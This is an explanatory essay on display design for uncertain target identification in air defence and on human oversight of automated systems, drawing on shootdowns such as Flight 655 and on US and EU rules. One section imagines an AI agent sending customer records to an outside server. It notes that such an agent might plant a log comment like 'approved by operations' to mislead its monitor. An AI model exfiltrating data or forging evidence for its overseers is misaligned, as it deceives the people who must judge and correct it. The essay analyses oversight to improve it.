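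The conformal sets avoided this harm, but a person can hardly read 91 labels in a few seconds. Air-defence systems use far fewer categories, so an uncertain classifier would soon list all of them. That list would be quick to read and would reflect the classifier's uncertainty, but the crew could not tell from it which identity was most likely.

### Leaving the answer blank

A classifier can also abstain, or give no label, when its evidence is too weak. The table suggests that this would help with the images that had the largest sets, where people were about as accurate with no display as with a conformal set and could have been spared reading it. For the other hard images, hiding the set would have cut their accuracy by almost half. A rule for abstaining therefore has to account for how well people would do without help, as well as how uncertain the classifier is.

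*On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* describes a system that leaves some cases to a person so it can show smaller prediction sets for the rest. In an experiment with 120 people, participants found these sets more useful than ordinary conformal sets. Cresswell and colleagues object that the researchers had hand-picked the images, partly to show cases in which the sets were smaller. The result is therefore weak evidence of how such a system would perform on unselected cases.

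Abstention may also change how people treat the labels they see. Swaroop and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied more on advice when it appeared less often. Their second experiment found the same effect: people who saw immediate advice on only some puzzles followed poor advice more than people who saw it on every puzzle. The effect disappeared under time pressure, possibly because time pressure had already increased reliance. But the puzzles without advice were random, whereas a well-designed classifier would abstain on the cases it was most likely to get wrong. Its remaining labels would then deserve more trust, but people might still trust them too much.

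## Designing the display of an uncertain classification

An identification aid can estimate its uncertainty correctly and still mislead a crew if the screen shows only its answer. In several of the shootdowns, information aboard the ship or in the control station would have cast doubt on the wrong label, but the crew did not connect it with the contact in time. A better display could help crews make that connection. Nobody seems to have tested the measures proposed here as a set with combat crews, so the case for each rests on the failures it might have prevented and on experiments with simpler tasks.

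### Where a label comes from

On the Vincennes, an operator's guess appeared beside the aircraft's symbol as if it were the system's own data. A display can prevent this by separating measurements, software's inferences and anything a person has typed. It could put a typed label in quotation marks, followed by the console it came from and the reason for it. The officers who tried the TADMUS prototype liked its similar list of evidence, but that is weak support for the design. Neyedli and colleagues' experiment suggests showing each item's reliability with the item rather than in a separate panel. Giving a reason adds a few seconds of typing per label. Hurried operators will leave it blank, and the screen should then show that no reason was entered.

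The display should also show each item's source and age, because an old radio reply or an outdated record of a building otherwise looks just like a new one. A time stamp alone may not help much, because Bryant and Smith's volunteers could not compensate for a late map even when they knew about the delay. Software can make that correction. For example, it could draw a circle around an aircraft's last known position to show how far the aircraft might have flown since. If the position is one minute old and the aircraft flies at 380 knots, the radius would be just over six nautical miles. These circles would soon overlap on a busy screen.

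The display should show reports that share a source as one entry, such as "F-14: one radio reply, repeated by three people". There is good evidence that people miss this kind of overlap, since radiologists seemed to treat an AI's findings as independent of their own, but hardly any on whether marking it on a screen would help. Marking could also mislead crews, because software can't trace what people repeat over a headset, and Link 16 transmits a final identity without the evidence behind it. If the display marks only the duplicates it can trace, crews may assume that every unmarked report is independent.

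### Trends and alternatives

A line plotting an aircraft's altitude over the last few minutes shows whether it is climbing or descending, which a single reading cannot. Such a line might have exposed the false reports of a descent in 1988. The TADMUS prototype had one, but the trial tested the whole display, so its results don't show how much the line helped. A smoothed line lags behind the aircraft's movements, so an attacker that has just begun to dive may still appear level for some seconds. The display should therefore show the latest raw reading beside the line.

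Only one officer on the Vincennes is known to have suggested that the contact was an airliner after it was called an F-14. A display could keep the leading alternative visible until the evidence rules it out. In the image-labelling experiments, a single label misled people when the pictures were hard for the classifier, which gives this idea some support. But if every contact reads "airliner or fighter", crews will get used to this and stop reading the alternative. Designers could show the alternative only when its probability exceeds a threshold, such as 5%, but to choose the threshold they would have to judge how much worse one mistake is than the other.

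### Faults and wrong settings

The Gettysburg's new watch did not know that the ship's IFF was failing, so they could not tell how little a missing reply meant. Wang and colleagues' experiment supports reporting such faults on the display.

Too many fault reports can also confuse people. Kahn and colleagues describe Air France Flight 447, which crashed in the Atlantic in 2009 after ice made its speed readings inconsistent and the autopilot shut off. The pilots faced so many alerts that they could hardly tell what was happening. A fault notice is more useful beside the contacts it affects than as a red light on another panel, because an operator who reads "No reply; receiver losing about half of replies" next to a contact knows how to treat the silence.

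Wrong settings are harder to catch because no component has failed. In Iran's account of PS752, a false north setting turned every bearing by the same angle but left distance and altitude correct. Software can look for this pattern by comparing radar contacts with the positions that aircraft broadcast. Suppose an airliner broadcasts its position as 20 kilometres to the southeast. The radar shows nothing there, but shows a contact at the same distance and height, 107 degrees further round. One such match could be a coincidence, but if three aircraft are all displaced by the same angle, a wrong setting is by far the most likely explanation.

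The check needs a receiver for those broadcasts, a radar that is switched on and some traffic in view. By Iran's account, it would have had about seven minutes to work. An enemy could broadcast false positions to rotate the picture, so the software should raise an alert and leave the correction to a person.

### Labels that expire and contacts without one

The Vincennes's display still showed the "F-14" tag when the captain fired, about four minutes after an operator typed it. A label could instead expire after perhaps a minute unless a new measurement supported it, returning the contact to "unknown" with the old evidence still listed. Returning it to "unknown assumed enemy" would still present the contact as a presumed enemy without new evidence.

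A friendly identity based on a valid encrypted reply should not expire while the radar holds the track. If the radar loses the aircraft, the system should offer the old identity again when a contact reappears nearby. This might have saved the Gettysburg's first target, if Eyer's sources are right. No experiment seems to have tested expiring labels, and they could add a lot of work. With 50 contacts and a one-minute limit, a crew would have to renew almost one label a second and would soon do so without checking. Software would therefore have to renew most labels from fresh measurements.

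A classifier should also be able to abstain, though the experiments with altered images suggest that this helps only when it has a very long list of possible labels. Each time it abstains, the crew must identify the contact themselves, possibly at the worst moment.

### Gaining time

An overseer, the person with authority to accept, reject or stop what a system proposes, may benefit more from another minute to decide than from any change to the label. An alert could sound when a contact first looks likely to need a decision, before the software has assigned it an identity. Earlier alerts rest on weaker evidence, so more of them will be false. Extra time also doesn't help correct an error that every new reading repeats.

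The overseer can use the time for steps that are easy to undo, such as asking a neighbouring unit to look at the contact or radioing it without naming an aircraft type. Designers should check that each step really is easy to undo, since by Hawley's account the launch that destroyed the Navy Hornet began with an order only to ready the launchers. The control for each step should show what the machine will do next.

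### One contact on two displays

In a hypothetical case modelled on Flight 655, a contact is 15 miles from a warship and flying towards it. The first display shows the contact's symbol, range, course and speed, with the tag "F-14".

The second has a headline: "Airliner or fighter. F-14 rests on one reply, possibly from another aircraft." Below it are the details.

| Item | Reading | Source | Age |
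|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 11,000 feet, up from 7,000 two minutes ago | Ship's radar; transponder agrees | 2 seconds |
| Speed | 380 knots, steady | Ship's radar | 2 seconds |
| Mode 3 | 6760; civil and military aircraft both use this mode | Transponder, matched to this track | 5 seconds |
| Mode 2 | 1100, linked to F-14s; came from 47 miles when the contact was at 34 | Manual interrogation | 3 minutes, not repeated |
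| Typed label | "F-14" | Identification desk, from the Mode 2 reply | 3 minutes |
| Headquarters | "F-14" | Repeats this ship's own report | 2 minutes |
| Alternative | Airliner, scheduled 27 minutes before this contact took off | Flight schedule | Today's edition |

Suppose the odds that an aircraft from this airfield is a fighter are 1 to 9, and that a matching Mode 2 code is 30 times as likely from a fighter as from an airliner. An officer with the first display who hears about the code will put the chance of a fighter at 77%. If the officer also counts headquarters as a second source of equal weight, the estimate rises to 99%. The second display shows that the reply came from 13 miles behind the contact. If that cuts the code's likelihood ratio from 30 to 2, the chance of a fighter is 18%, and the message from headquarters does not change it.

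The numbers are invented, but the example shows that one cell in the table can provide most of the evidence against a label. If the aircraft had really been an F-14 replying in Mode 2, the reply would have come from the contact's own range, and the same display would have supported the label. A fighter that sent only a civil code would be harder to recognise on either screen.

Such a display depends on records that a ship may not keep. On the Vincennes, readings from the hand-operated interrogator did not always reach the main computer, so changing the screen alone could not have produced that row.

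### An AI monitor with one minute

Companies face a similar problem when one AI system watches another. Suppose a software agent, an AI program that carries out tasks on a company's computers, starts sending files to an outside server. A monitor flags the action, and an overseer has one minute to halt or allow it. A poor display would show "Data theft, 92%" and an operator's note, "This agent has been acting strangely." A better one would show:

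- **Measured:** The agent has sent 40 of 900 megabytes of customer records. The transfer began six seconds ago.
- **Inferred:** The monitor puts the chance of theft at 92%. Engineers last checked its scores against known cases before the agent's latest update.
- **Operator's note:** Three days old, written after an alert from this same monitor.
- **Alternative:** A planned backup. A work order from yesterday names the server.
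- **Possible fault:** The list of approved servers is five weeks old.
- **First step:** Pause the transfer. The agent can resume it later.

The poor display makes the score and the note look like two separate reasons for suspicion. The better display shows that both come from the monitor and that an old list may explain the alert. The overseer can pause the transfer and call whoever wrote the work order.

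The absence of an alert needs similar care. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a conference talk on automation bias in safety reviews, Stein (2026) warns that reviewers treat the lack of an alert as evidence even when it reflects only the limits of what the system can detect. An overseer who sees no alert should be able to find out which logs the monitor was reading.

The analogy with air defence fails at the most important point, because a company can usually restart a halted job, whereas a missile strike is irreversible. In software, the irreversible choice is often to allow the action, since the company cannot take back records that have left its network, so the sensible default is often to pause. If missing a theft is 1,000 times as bad as pausing harmless work, a pause is worthwhile whenever the chance of theft exceeds about 0.1%. The software can pause the job first, then give the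 overseer much longer than a minute to decide whether to resume it. An abrupt stop can itself do damage in some cases, such as during a half-finished database change or in a program that controls hospital equipment.

Even short halts can take up a lot of time in total. Suppose agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which ten are harmful, and the monitor flags nine of those ten and 1% of the rest. It will raise about 1,009 alerts, and only one in 112 will be for a harmful action. At a minute each, reviewing them would take nearly 17 hours a day. An overseer who has allowed a hundred harmless actions in a row will probably not examine the next one closely.

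Companies have one advantage over navies because they can record everything an agent does, replay it, and plant harmless test cases to measure how often the monitor and the overseer are wrong. But an agent may write some of the evidence people use to judge it. For example, it may have written a log comment that looks like human-entered context, such as "approved by operations."

### Slower crews and more misses

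The second display takes longer to read than the tag "F-14", but it is less clear whether it slows the whole crew. The TADMUS teams asked fewer questions when they had the fuller display, so reading may replace slower conversation. But longer lists of labels slowed people slightly in the image-labelling experiment. The best compromise is probably a short headline with the details underneath. Anything that contradicts the label has to be in the headline, not on a separate tab, where the Patriot crews' speed data was.

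A more serious objection is that a screen full of caveats could endanger the crew by leading a captain to wait too long, with results like those on the USS Stark. But a calibrated display would also sometimes show that a contact with a reassuring civil code had passed the captain's threshold for firing. Bryant and Smith's video game provides some evidence that an aid can reduce both kinds of error together. The published TADMUS results cannot show whether the same is true of naval crews.

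### What a person's approval adds

All these measures depend on somebody using the display to make a real decision. Military Times' *The military’s fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) argues that a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions is "not a safeguard but a design failure", because attention drifts and skills decay. Hawley similarly writes, in a passage quoted by Breaking Defense, that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a similar concern about speed from a hearing in Washington in September 2026.

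The experiments partly support these critics, since in several of them people with an aid did worse than the aid alone. But people have also prevented wrong launches. In 2003, for example, Patriot officers held fire on the second Hornet.

The value of human approval depends on how often the machine is wrong. Suppose the person catches a third of wrong recommendations to fire, as Skitka's students did with their aid's wrong instructions, but also rejects 5% of correct ones. If 10 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the person prevents about three wrongful shootdowns and lets about 50 real attackers through. If 500 are wrong, the person prevents about 167 wrongful shootdowns and lets 25 attackers through. Approval therefore helps most when the machine is often wrong, or when the person has information the machine lacks, such as which friendly aircraft are still in the air.

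*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, accepts the critics' premise but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that people cannot keep up with the volume of data and the pace of decisions in future wars, and that the United States should start experimenting with more autonomy in training now. Its evidence is mostly about labour, such as the fact that a single drone strike in Ukraine can require three to six people. It gives no error rates for systems that choose targets on their own, so it cannot show that removing the person would make identification more accurate.

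Designers also tend to assume that people will respond as planned. Kahn and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 Max, whose new flight-control software contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019. US investigators found that pilots on those flights, and on an earlier one that landed safely, did not react to the software's mistakes as Boeing had assumed in its hazard assessment. If an approval step relies on an overseer noticing a conflict within a minute, designers need to test whether overseers notice it in that time.

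### Patriot and Aegis

The same 2024 report by Kahn and colleagues, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, a similar system. Both systems have four modes: people identify every track, software identifies tracks, software also recommends targets, or software fires unless someone stops it. The Army's 2002 guidance made the automatic engagement mode the default for Patriot. The Navy has several trained sailors help identify a track, and they can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues call the Army's approach a bias towards the system and the Navy's a bias towards the human, and conclude that neither is fail-safe.

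That conclusion is sound, but the report, like the West Point paper, wrongly states that Aegis identified Flight 655 as a civilian aircraft.

The report also quotes a 1991 Navy training manual, which warns that IFF equipment may be faulty, as a sign of healthy scepticism. But the manual then says that if time is short and no correct reply arrives, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". This contradicts the warning, because a missing reply is weaker evidence of an enemy if the equipment may be faulty.

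A few incidents in two services cannot show which policy is safer, especially because Patriot crews facing ballistic missiles have much less time. The Gettysburg case suggests that letting people decide helps little if they do not know their equipment is failing. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users, consistent design, and regular reviews of whether policy still fits what a system can do. Such reviews would have been particularly useful for Patriot in 2003, when the default suited missile attack but the airspace was full of friendly aircraft.

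### What the rules require

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets US policy on such weapons. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, give clear feedback on the system's status and show which actions the system will perform. Relevant staff must also be able to inspect the data sources. These rules would support fault reports and clearly marked launch controls, but they do not mention the age of evidence, shared sources or alternative identities.

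The directive also requires a system to stop or consult its operator if it cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its users intended. This resembles abstention, but the directive does not list doubt about a target's identity as a trigger.

The directive requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts operator-supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, a description that fits Patriot and Aegis. An article in War on the Rocks defends the exemption, arguing that existing reviews are sufficient. Patriot's history makes that doubtful, since tests had revealed errors in how it classified tracks and the Army did not warn crews. Exempt systems must still meet the directive's design and testing rules. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the directive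 lists faulty interaction between people and machines and degraded communications among the possible causes of failure, and both contributed to the shootdowns.

These rules may already have changed. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. According to Senator Ruben Gallego's office, the order called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego warned that a hasty revision could cut testing and human judgment.

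Others want the directive to cover more. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a House committee's defence bill would extend it to mission planning. CSIS wants the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that selects targets. Either change could bring the directive to bear on systems such as Maven, which helps choose targets but does not carry a warhead. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes certifying systems before the military awards a contract, when design choices are still open to review.

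The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers of "high-risk" civilian systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to build them so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them safely. A monitor for an ordinary company's software agents would probably not count as high-risk. The Article 14 duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

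Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since training about the bias did not reduce omission errors in Skitka's experiment. The rule is stricter for software that identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Separate checks would have helped on the Vincennes, where operators repeated one another's reports, but two people who look at the same faulty screen can still make the same mistake.
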